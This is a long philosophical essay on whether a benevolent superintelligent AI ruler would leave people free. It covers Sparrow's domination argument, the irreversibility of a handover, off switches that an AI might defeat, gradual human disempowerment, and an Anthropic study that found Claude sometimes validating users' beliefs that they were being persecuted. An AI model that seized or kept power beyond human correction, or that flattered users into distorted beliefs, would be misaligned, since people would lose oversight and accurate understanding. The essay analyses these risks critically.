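With present systems, someone can nearly always step in, even though people can't always predict what the systems will do. Anthropic could read its models' transcripts, replay the incidents from chosen points and train newer models that misbehaved less. But much of this control came after the incidents, because the company's tests before release had not shown how serious the problem was.

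In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more about interest rates than a legislature does, but legislators can still judge its record and change its powers. A superintelligence might reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislators far better than they understood it. Rost examines six requirements for legitimate authority, including accountability and non-domination, and finds structural problems with meeting four of them. He thinks better institutions could address two of these problems by limiting what the system may decide and helping society cope if it fails. He sees no institutional remedy for domination by something permanently more capable than the people it governs.

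Rost also expects the checks on such a system to weaken together. Courts, auditors and legislatures can usually make up for each other's failures because each can reach its own judgement. If none of them could understand the system's decisions, they would all fail for the same reason. This hypothesis concerns machines that may never exist in the form he imagines. Other AI systems might also help people oversee them, but people would then need a way to know whether those systems were reliable.

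Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers a different safeguard, a superintelligence designed so that it could never want to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit and wonders whether something so constrained would still be an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit similarly accepts that an internal obstacle can reduce domination only if it disables someone as a deep-seated neurosis might. A superintelligence with that sort of obstacle would lack one power that a master has. But its designers would have had to decide which human interests it could never act against, and everyone else would have to live with their choice.

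## Whether a benevolent and competent AI ruler would leave people free

Suppose the designers choose well, and the AI they build wants what is good for people, understands it better than they do, and governs more wisely than any government has. This is the stronger version of the replacement argument in its best form, and pointing out that a real AI might fail does not answer it.

### Government as a service

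In "Against Against Handover", Alexander treats the state as a service provider, and services may be automated. Lifts used to have operators, and passengers are no less free now that they press the buttons themselves. If courts exist to settle disputes quickly and fairly, an AI that did so better and for a tenth of the price would seem to be the same sort of improvement. Asking a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, the most sweeping of Alexander's five forms of handover, goes much further than automating a service. Teslo quotes him as saying that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". As with the gardener in his earlier essay, he is making a claim about what would turn out best, not about freedom.

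A lift passenger still chooses the floor, though. A town that hires a company to collect its rubbish still decides how often the lorries come and whether to renew the contract. Citizens likewise use government to decide which services they want and who should pay for them. An AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would make such decisions as well as carry them out.

A defender may reply that citizens hardly do that job now. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two co-authors estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Giving up so small a chance seems worthwhile in return for good government. But the estimate measures one person's influence, and people get most of their protection from the influence they have together. A woman in a safe constituency who never votes still lives under politicians whom other voters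 can remove.

### When it makes sense to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most careful account of government as a service in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his service conception of authority, a directive normally binds people if following it is likely to help them act on the reasons they already have better than working things out for themselves would. The directive then replaces their own judgement of the case. Suppose a woman who picks mushrooms can tell whether one is safe 90 per cent of the time, and a guide can tell 99 per cent of the time. If she obeys the guide only when she agrees with him, she will be wrong about ten mushrooms in every hundred, the same as without a guide. She can reduce that to one only if she also obeys him when she disagrees.

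Raz held that authority varies by person and by subject. He thought the government's rulings on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist, even though they bind everyone else. A superintelligence would know more than even the pharmacologist, so its authority would have fewer exceptions than any government's.

Raz also held that a directive binds only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, a limit he spelled out in a 2006 essay, "The Problem of Authority". An AI might choose people's husbands and wives better than they would, but most people would still want to choose for themselves. It is less clear how much of politics the limit covers. Citizens don't need to decide for themselves when to open a sluice gate, but they might reasonably want to decide whether to allow assisted dying, even at the risk of deciding badly. Raz might not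 have agreed, since he valued democracy largely for its results. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz criticised him for this in 2003, arguing that a government's legitimacy depends on how it makes decisions and not only on how good they are.

Even if Hershovitz is wrong, Raz's theory offers less support for a handover than it seems to. It explains when people should follow a directive, but it gives no reason to make the source of the directive impossible to remove. A patient may have good reason to follow her surgeon's advice without having any reason to let the surgeon forbid her to see another one. Raz did think that political authority needs real power, because laws solve few problems if few people obey them. But a government that can be voted out can still have enough power to collect taxes from unwilling people.

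### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that he would like to be the family pet. Sparrow argues that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. Set out step by step, the argument is:

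1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and nothing forces it to respect their interests as they themselves judge them.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices.
4. People could not force it to respect their interests, because it would outwit any attempt to limit its power.
5. Friendliness affects what the AI wants to do and leaves it just as able to interfere.
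6. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence.

Anyone who defines freedom as non-interference will reject the opening premise, as Kramer did with his example of the gentle giant. But even a kind ruler interferes a good deal by collecting taxes and enforcing laws, so people under an AI government would not be completely free by that definition either.

Sparrow doesn't try to prove the empirical claim that people could not restrain the AI. He calls it an article of faith among the writers he criticises. They worry about making AI friendly because they expect it to be too clever to control, so they can hardly answer him by saying that people would control it.

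Sparrow considers a friendly AI that would ask people what they wanted, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions, much as an executive serves a legislature. He replies that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly AI would justify itself, but people would not be able to stop it.

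This may ask too much, because few peoples could defeat their own army. But they can refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces, who had prepared to stop them, pulled back. Even a dictatorship needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, and many of them will have neighbours or relatives in the crowd. So a republic's freedom also depends partly on what armed people are willing to do, but there are many of them and they have to live under the government that results. An AI that commanded its own machines would not need anybody's cooperation.

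### Whose interests

Sparrow mostly allows that an AI could be friendly to humanity. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that humanity is a single thing an AI could be friendly to. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control. No intelligence is perfectly aligned even with itself, so none could be perfectly aligned with everyone else. A ruler that ended this competition for good would create permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject their disempowerment. He concludes that no single force could be trusted with authority over all wills.

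Losing is common in a democracy too, but the losers can usually try again. Someone who wants more public housing may lose one election and win the next. If an AI settled the question permanently by weighing everybody's interests, the result might be fairer than most election results, but people who disagreed with the weighting would have no way to challenge it. Zhou's argument is weaker against an AI that kept the peace and let people keep arguing about everything else. He also claims that everybody who seeks power puts their own interests first. That may be true of people, but applying it to an AI built to be different assumes the point in dispute.

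### Training and constitutions

One reply to Sparrow is that training would bind the AI to people's interests. Pettit's two tests of arbitrary power give different results here. Suppose an AI rations antibiotics so that they keep working, and refuses them to a child with a mild ear infection. The refusal is correct, and the child's mother would accept the reasons for it. If training has made the AI unable to act otherwise, it is forced to track her interests and seems to pass the 1997 test. It fails the 2012 test, because neither she nor her fellow citizens have any control over the rationing. By then Pettit had written that people dominate someone when they act on their own interpretation of that person's interests and discount the person's own interpretation as inferior.

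The 1997 book does not fully support the claim that such an AI would leave people free, either. Sparrow quotes a later passage in which Pettit writes that a decision can avoid being arbitrary because people can "more or less effectively contest" it. Pettit was presumably thinking of human officials, who rarely keep to other people's interests for long unless somebody can challenge them. For officials, then, tracking people's interests and being open to challenge usually go together. But a well-trained AI might track everyone's interests perfectly while nobody could contest its decisions.

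Designers might instead train the AI to obey whatever people collectively decide. This would seem to give people more control, because the AI's behaviour would change when they changed their minds. But if they could do nothing if it stopped obeying, their control would always depend on its willingness to obey, just as a slave whose master grants his every request still depends on the master's indulgence.

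A written constitution has the same weakness if the AI enforces it on itself. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, and the worst of Stalin's terror began within a year. In July 1974, by contrast, the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, and he obeyed and resigned about two weeks later. Both countries had a written constitution, but the United States also had judges, members of Congress and officials who were ready to act on it and whose positions did not depend on the president's goodwill.

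An AI might keep to its constitution far more reliably than Stalin kept to his. But like the water board with its published rules, it would fail the 2012 test if people had no share in controlling that constitution. An AI that interprets its own constitution will also decide what "privacy" covers once machines can infer a person's illnesses from their shopping. Sparrow points out that fixing an AI's motives makes this worse, because its idea of people's interests would stay the same while their own idea changed.

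### Whether people could agree to it

People might consent to give the AI its power. Most would refuse at present, since Williams reports that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that even some people in the AI industry want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. Zhou states, "I do not consent." But opinion could change if AI had ended several diseases, so it still matters whether real consent would keep people free.

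In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery. He generally wanted to let people make their own mistakes because he valued their freedom to choose, but a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he said that a free system would allow the sale. Whichever of them is right, the man is no longer free after the sale, even if his consent means that nobody has wronged him.

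Consent leaves people free when they keep control of what they have agreed to. Andrea, who gave Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, could get it back by giving a day's notice. If she had told him never to return it, whatever she said later, she would have been subject to his will from then on. So even in 1997 Pettit gave little weight to consent, and held that state power is not arbitrary only if people can always contest it.

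A permanent handover would also bind people who had not been born when it happened. In 1689 the English Parliament submitted itself and its "posterities" to William and Mary for ever, and a century later Edmund Burke used this as an argument against choosing a new form of government. Thomas Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation owns the ones that follow it. He thought that an old law stays in force because the living could repeal it and have not done so, which counts as their consent. That reasoning would justify an AI government that each generation could dismiss, but not one that nobody could dismiss, because keeping it would then prove nothing about what people wanted. Zhou, whose daughter was about to be born when he wrote his essay, feared that she would be swept up in "a future of someone else's design".

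The closest historical parallel may be Newfoundland, a self-governing dominion until it ran out of money. In 1933 its legislature voted, without consulting the public, to suspend itself in return for British help. From February 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed by London ran the country with no elected parliament. They built cottage hospitals and reorganised the civil service, though many Newfoundlanders stayed desperately poor until the war brought work. Britain had promised to restore self-government once the country could support itself and its people asked for the change. The budget was in surplus by the early 1940s, but the British government delayed this until after the war. When Newfoundlanders finally voted, in June 1948, about 14 per cent chose to keep the commission.

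The commission seems to have been fairly competent and mostly well-meaning, and the legislature had agreed to it. But Newfoundlanders could not end it when they wanted to, because only London could. They later got a vote in good part because Britain was a democracy with little wish to keep them.

### Taking power back

Most of the republican objection would disappear if people really could take power back. A useful test is whether the off switch would work even if the AI did not want it to. If it would work only because the AI had promised to respect it, the AI would still decide whether people could take power back.

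To use a working switch, people also have to be able to find out that something is wrong, agree among themselves and act before anyone can stop them. Zhou gives a small example of how AI could make this harder. When he shows Claude Fable 5.2 his unpublished essays, or as few as ten or twelve messages from his own conversations with Claude, it often identifies him as the writer. He now assumes that he can't write anonymously. Paine published *Common Sense*, his call for American independence, without his name in January 1776, when it was treason. An AI ruler with Claude's ability could have identified him the same day. A benevolent one would leave him alone, but people would then be able to organise against it only because it allowed them to.

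It also matters who controls the switch, as it did with Rosa's housing list. The 2012 test requires citizens to share that control equally and to be able to contest how it is used. A government could meet that standard if it could manage without the AI for a few months. It is much harder to see how a government could meet it with a superintelligence, if Sparrow and the writers he criticises are right that such a system would defeat any attempt to restrain it.

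So revocability can answer the charge of domination, but an AI that citizens can dismiss against its will is a very capable civil servant rather than a ruler. Alexander's request that the AI arrange the world as it sees fit seems to give up the power to dismiss it. People could later ask for control back, but the AI would decide whether to return it.

### A ruler nobody would want to remove

Perhaps people would never make that other request, because the AI governed so well. Leaders in AI who talk about a good future often mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In Parekh's description, benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation without scarcity, and humans live well in their care. Banks's humans can leave the Culture, and sometimes whole factions do, but most stay because life there is very good.

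A benevolent and competent AI ruler would do well on the 1997 test, since it would track people's interests better than they could themselves. It would fail the 2012 test if people never tried to remove it only because they were content. Berlin found a related problem in his own theory. If freedom means that nothing prevents people from doing what they want, a slave can become free by ceasing to want whatever his master forbids. Berlin thought this absurd and concluded that freedom depends on the options people have as well as the ones they want. For the same reason, if nobody wants to remove a ruler, that is good evidence that people are happy but not that they are free, especially if the ruler can influence what they want.

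Mill raised a different worry in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill imagined a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people. He expected the people to lose interest in public affairs, and then the ability to think about them, because nothing they thought would make any difference. This would damage their character more than their freedom, and elected governments can do the same damage. A wise AI might try to prevent it by leaving people problems to solve, but it would then be controlling them as Rousseau's tutor controlled his pupil, by arranging what he was free to do.

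### What the lost freedom is worth

About 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, most of them from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. A mother who has lost a child to malaria might reasonably care little that an AI has power over her that it doesn't use. Anyone who calls a benevolent AI ruler a master has to take her view seriously, because showing that a handover would take away people's freedom doesn't show that they should refuse it. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he thinks they should see this as a "threat rather than promise".

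AI could save some lives without ruling people, however. A new malaria vaccine works equally well whoever controls the courts. Suppose an AI that people could overrule would save 9 million lives a year, and one they could not overrule would save 10 million, because people sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Giving up their freedom would then save an extra 1 million lives a year, not 10 million. Losing 1 million lives a year would still be terrible, and is about as many as die on the world's roads. A republican who wants people to keep the power to overrule the AI has to say that it is worth that many deaths, or give some reason to expect fewer.

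One such reason has nothing to do with freedom. Over a century, the extra million a year comes to 100 million lives. Suppose there is also a probability *p* that the AI is not benevolent after all and kills all 8 billion people alive, which people could have prevented if they had kept the power to stop it. Counting only lives, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 100 million = *p* × 8 billion,

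which makes *p* about 1.2 per cent. So even someone who cared nothing for self-government should keep the check unless they were nearly 99 per cent sure of the AI. The calculation leaves out future generations, and it depends on people noticing the danger in time, which they might not. It also has no force if the AI is certain to be benevolent, but nobody who actually had to make the choice could be certain of that.

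If giving an AI power over people would save lives, the loss of freedom would have to be weighed against the lives saved. There is no agreed way to compare the two, but some trades are clearly better than others, because domination can cover few choices or many, and last for weeks or forever. In emergencies, the Roman republic sometimes appointed a dictator, who had sweeping powers but normally held them for at most six months. Romans accepted this for centuries, even though they hated kings. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar took it for life. Letting an AI direct the response to a pandemic for six months would resemble the older arrangement, provided that people could be sure of getting their powers back. Giving it permanent control of everything in return for slightly faster economic growth would be a far worse trade.

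Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that people shouldn't want to be completely free. Sparrow's reasoning applies equally well to God, who could interfere with anyone and whom nobody could overthrow, so anyone who accepts it should hope that God does not exist. Some atheists do, such as the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who compared living under God to living in a celestial North Korea. But Luck expects many people to find this conclusion hard to accept, and suggests that they should want only as much freedom as still allows a good ruler to step in for the right reasons. The comparison with God is imperfect, because nobody has to decide whether to create God, whereas a few companies could create an AI ruler that everyone else would have to live under.

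Luck also imagines two futures in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one, their AI cannot act against human interests, and they go ahead. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. But that AI is protecting others from a massacre, which is a much stronger reason to interfere than improving people's own lives. The example might justify an AI that only prevents atrocities. However, an AI strong enough to stop humanity from waging a galactic war would also be strong enough to control other parts of human life, such as schools, and only its own restraint would prevent it from doing so. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

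The example also suggests an argument that republicans should find uncomfortable. Pettit wants to reduce domination overall, including domination by employers and husbands, and an AI ruler might do that better than any state has. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. If an AI freed a man who had been working off his grandfather's debt in a brick kiln, he would still have a master, but one that might never interfere with him rather than one who watched him all day. Luck quotes Pettit's 1997 remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he had described. However, Pettit was asking who could be trusted to hold office under the republic's checks, not who could be trusted to rule without them.

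The man from the kiln might still be right to accept the AI as his ruler. A citizen of a country with honest courts and regular elections would give up much more and gain less. A global handover would put both of them under the AI's rule, and neither could reverse it.

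## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans might lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power or any parliament voting to give it up. Companies, ministries and households would each replace some human work with AI because it was cheaper or better, and after enough of these replacements very little would still depend on people. Kulveit and his colleagues think the loss could become permanent and that, in the worst case, people might be unable to get food and shelter.

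### How the loss would happen

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit control, because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. For example, few of Charles I's subjects could vote, but he needed their money. He governed England without a parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 mainly because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues point out that implicit control is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

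AI would weaken implicit control by doing the work that people do now. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but the workers could usually move to jobs that no machine could do. A system that could do nearly every job, including new ones, would leave them few jobs to move to. Explicit control would then weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to care what they want, and a government that needs nothing from its citizens has less reason to hold honest elections.

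Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute economic disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer every year while their share of all wealth shrinks. Disempowerment is absolute when companies that run on AI outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful today. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep spreading a belief however badly it served the people who held it. States have also needed people to staff their offices and carry their guns. A government with automated police would not face the reluctance that helped protect the marchers in Leipzig.

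Losses in one of these domains would speed up losses in the others. Suppose a bank replaces most of its staff with AI and spends part of the savings on lobbying. The legislature relaxes its limits on automated lending, and the bank's competitors have to automate as well. The banks all advertise on AI-written news sites, which rarely describe the change as a problem, so the next relaxation passes more easily. People usually hope to use one system to correct another, for example by electing a government that will restrain the banks, but this fails if the government is also coming to need people less.

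*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this sequence because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence that the process has begun, it cites social media algorithms, which it says have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for such large effects is mixed. During the 2020 American election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmically ranked feed to a chronological one. After three months, they detected no change in those users' polarisation. Three months may be too short to change anyone's politics, but the result does not support the idea of a rapid spiral.

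*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stopped improving while employers still needed people for a third of all work, those people would keep considerable leverage. But the thesis only requires progress to continue until AI is cheaper than people at most of the work that matters. AI has improved quickly since Kulveit and his colleagues wrote.

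### Why markets have served people

This thesis shows that the comparison between AI and markets is incomplete. Markets have served people partly because they depended on them as both workers and buyers. Nobody controls the price of bread, but bakers have had to please human customers, and most customers have had money because some employer needed their work. If AI companies traded mainly with each other, their market would be just as impersonal as today's markets, but companies would have far less reason to produce bread.

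Something similar has happened on a small scale. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. Many of those families found work in Glasgow or emigrated to Canada, where people still needed human labour. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than humans, displaced people would have no similar place to find work.

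Taylor's point that workers can leave a bad employer for a better one also depends on employers needing workers. Threatening to leave works only if the employer wants the worker to stay, and having a hundred competing employers offers no protection if none of them is hiring. So even if today's markets dominate nobody, we have no reason to assume the same of a market that can function without people.

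### A stoppage by half the workforce

The effect on government can be put as a small calculation. Let *s* be the share of a state's revenue that comes from taxes on labour, and *f* the fraction of the workforce that stops working. If revenue from labour falls in proportion and nothing else changes, the state loses

*s* × *f*

of its revenue. With *s* at 70 per cent, a stoppage by half the workforce costs it 0.70 × 0.50, or 35 per cent. If *s* falls to 10 per cent, the same stoppage costs it 5 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but 70 per cent is not far-fetched. Personal income tax and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue in 2024, though part of that came from investments.

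Suppose two governments each have savings worth a fifth of a year's revenue. A 35 per cent shortfall would use up the first government's savings in about seven months. A 5 per cent shortfall would take four years to use up the second's, and hardly any strikers could go that long without pay. Even if the entire workforce stopped working, the second government would lose only a tenth of its revenue.

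The calculation probably understates the change. In an economy that runs on human labour, a stoppage that large would also close shops and factories, and so reduce revenue from taxes on sales and profits. If AI did most of the work, that revenue would keep coming in.

However, a few people can have great leverage if nobody can replace them. In January 2019, after the American government had been partly shut down for five weeks, the absence of about ten air traffic controllers delayed flights in New York and along the east coast. President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day. The controllers had leverage because planes couldn't land safely without them, not because of the taxes they paid. People would lose this kind of leverage last, or perhaps keep it if they insisted on keeping human controllers.

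### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from natural resources, usually oil, rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. The theory is that a ruler who doesn't need to tax people doesn't need to bargain with them, and can use the oil money to buy off opponents or pay for police. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a partial precedent for what AI might do.

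*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the output of AI models, extends the comparison to governments that would rely on taxes from AI. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, free healthcare and cheap fuel for their citizens. But Saudis can't vote out their king. Their situation is more instructive about freedom than a case of poverty would be, because it shows that a government can treat people generously without depending on them.

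Researchers have long disputed whether oil protects dictators. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Petroleum also seems to increase some types of corruption and, in certain conditions, to make violent conflict more likely in poorer countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that comparing countries with each other is misleading, since Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a dictatorship that scares off investors may have little besides oil to sell. They therefore gathered data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their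 reliance on oil and minerals grew. Venezuela fits their view, since it became a democracy in 1958 while its government relied largely on oil revenue.

Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that the effect of oil may have changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a far larger share. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data, allowing the effect to differ before and after this change, and found that oil had made a transition to democracy less likely since about 1980.

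If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the money reaches the government without passing through citizens' hands. The AI tax that *Position* proposes might pay for everyone's pension, but it would also put the government in much the same situation as an oil state. Leaving the profits with a few companies would avoid that, though it would give those companies the power that the money brings.

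Evidence from oil states moderately supports the idea that a government's independence from taxpayers helps keep a dictatorship in place. There is weaker support for the idea that such independence brings down established democracies. Norway was a democracy when drillers found oil there in 1969, and it still is. But Norway has continued to tax its people heavily, and every oil state still needs soldiers, nurses and clerks. A government that could get its revenue and its soldiers from AI would depend less on its people than any oil state has.

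### When losing influence becomes domination

People can lose influence without anyone gaining power over them. If a new motorway bypasses a village, its shopkeepers lose most of their trade, but they don't come under anyone's control. Gradual disempowerment becomes domination when people who can no longer influence a decision are still subject to whoever makes it, which may be an AI system, its owners or the officials who rely on it. The domination may also be structural, with no identifiable master, or come from many systems that each have little power.

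*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a scale for human influence that runs from 0 to 1, and treats the chance of losing that influence permanently as a separate matter. This is useful because people might have little influence this year but an excellent chance of regaining it, or the reverse. But as the paper acknowledges, a single number does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A country where one family controlled all the AI might score fairly high. Five narrower questions are more informative, and each has at least one observable measure.

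| Question | Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Who depends on whom? | Share of public revenue that comes from taxes on labour | Needs other than money, such as soldiers, and how far people depend on AI |
| Who could refuse? | Share of users who switch when a human service costs the same | People who would refuse only if others joined them |
| What would reversal cost? | Time and money a tax office needs to work for a week without AI | Skills that fade over years, and rivals who keep using AI |
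| Who can still understand the decisions? | How often officials correctly predict what the system will decide if one fact in a case changes | Rare cases, and correct guesses for the wrong reasons |
| Does anyone still use the formal power? | Share of deliberately planted mistakes that human reviewers reverse | Powers that work by deterrence, and reviewers who dare to reverse only small decisions |

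The share of revenue from labour, the measure of dependence, can fall for harmless reasons. If a country replaced its tax on wages with a tax on land, the share would plunge even though employers needed workers as much as before. A falling share is therefore a reason to look at the other questions. If a city's water office also failed a week-long trial without its AI system, and its officials could no longer predict what the system would charge, the case that the city had lost control would be much stronger.

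A formal power can survive for centuries after it has stopped mattering. British monarchs can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and few people now regard the monarch as a check on Parliament. The same could happen to an official's right to overrule an AI system.

How often officials overrule the AI system is a poor measure of how well they catch its mistakes. Suppose they reverse 1 per cent of its decisions. The system might be wrong 1 per cent of the time, with officials catching every mistake, or wrong 10 per cent of the time, with officials catching one mistake in ten. An auditor could tell the difference by slipping 200 known mistakes into the decisions they review. Officials would reverse nearly all of them in the first case and only about 20 in the second. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays.

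### What the figures show so far

No government publishes the results of tests like these for AI, so the best evidence on dependence comes from ordinary economic statistics. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. In the official annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share was 53.0 per cent in 2021 and 50.9 per cent in 2025. If it stays below half for the whole of 2026, this will be the first such year since 1929, when it was 49.5 per cent according to the bureau.

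A second official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour, has fallen much further. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives it as 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The latest figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*, put it 1.6 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year before.

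AI can't explain most of this fall, much of which came in the 2000s, long before chatbots existed. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, and more recently to automation and potentially AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, partly credits AI for rising productivity, of which workers have received a shrinking share. That may be correct for the past year or two, but nobody has cleanly separated AI's contribution from that of high profits in other industries.

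These statistics also come closer to showing relative than absolute disempowerment, because workers were getting a smaller share of a larger total. In the last quarter of 2025, labour's share of business output fell to what was then a record low, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay, after inflation, had risen 1.3 per cent in a year.

If a state taxed every kind of income at the same rate, labour's share of its revenue would equal the share of income paid to employees. A strike by half the workforce would have cost such a state 26.5 per cent of its revenue in 2021 and would cost it 24.8 per cent now. At that pace of decline, labour's share would take almost sixty years to fall to 10 per cent. Kulveit and his colleagues would reasonably answer that the pace will change once AI can do most jobs, but then the figures for 2026 can't confirm their forecast. Those figures are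 still worth watching, because a fall of several points in a single year would be hard to blame on the decline of unions.

The most detailed evidence on influence over what people believe and do comes from conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

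Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. In one pattern, Claude agreed with users who believed that someone was persecuting them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

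The team also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never go back and tell Claude.

Two other results are more worrying than the low rates. In over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the proportion with moderate or severe risks rose, even within the riskiest subjects. Users also rated these risky conversations more favourably than average, so companies that train models on such ratings may teach the models to encourage dependence. But the people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the group may have changed over the year. The team also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score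 answers during training, and found that it did not clearly favour or discourage the risky ones.

The study has a large gap as a measure of freedom because it measures only whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it. By that definition, a clear-sighted prisoner can be fully empowered. Conversely, some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, but they could close the window whenever they liked. A warehouse worker who thinks his scheduling software is stupid is at greater risk of domination than those users, because he has to obey it to keep his job.

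The Anthropic (2026) Economic Index regularly tracks how people and businesses use Claude in different occupations and countries, and since January it has also estimated how much autonomy they give Claude. A steady rise in that autonomy would show that people were ceding more decisions, but not whether they could take them back. Testing that would require something like the week-long trial without AI.

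### Reasons to doubt that people would lose control

People may keep control by owning the AI. Someone who lives on dividends doesn't depend on an employer, and if everyone had a share in the AI companies, losing their wages might even make them freer. But the richest 10% of American households own about 90% of household-held shares. Wider ownership would also depend on whoever enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could direct companies they no longer understood, or that their property rights would be secure once they had nothing else to bargain with.

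Alaska shows both the promise and the weakness of such a scheme. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the authority to do it. In 2018 Alaskans elected a successor who promised larger dividends, but the legislature mostly refused to pay them. Owning a share of the oil money gave Alaskans an income, but their votes were the only protection for it, and a limited one.

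AI might also make citizens stronger. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have an AI adviser read a 900-page housing bill, explain how it would affect her rent and put her in touch with 3,000 neighbours who have the same complaint. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster systems. Such help is perhaps the best reason for optimism, because ignorance and the difficulty of organising have always weakened ordinary people. But landlords would have advisers too, and probably better ones. Even perfect advice doesn't create leverage, because a tenant who pays no taxes can't threaten to withhold them.

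The advisers would also need to be accountable to the people they advise. If one company supplied them to everybody, a small change in how they described a bill could shift millions of people's opinions at once. Advisers would be much safer if each citizen could replace their own and others could check its advice.

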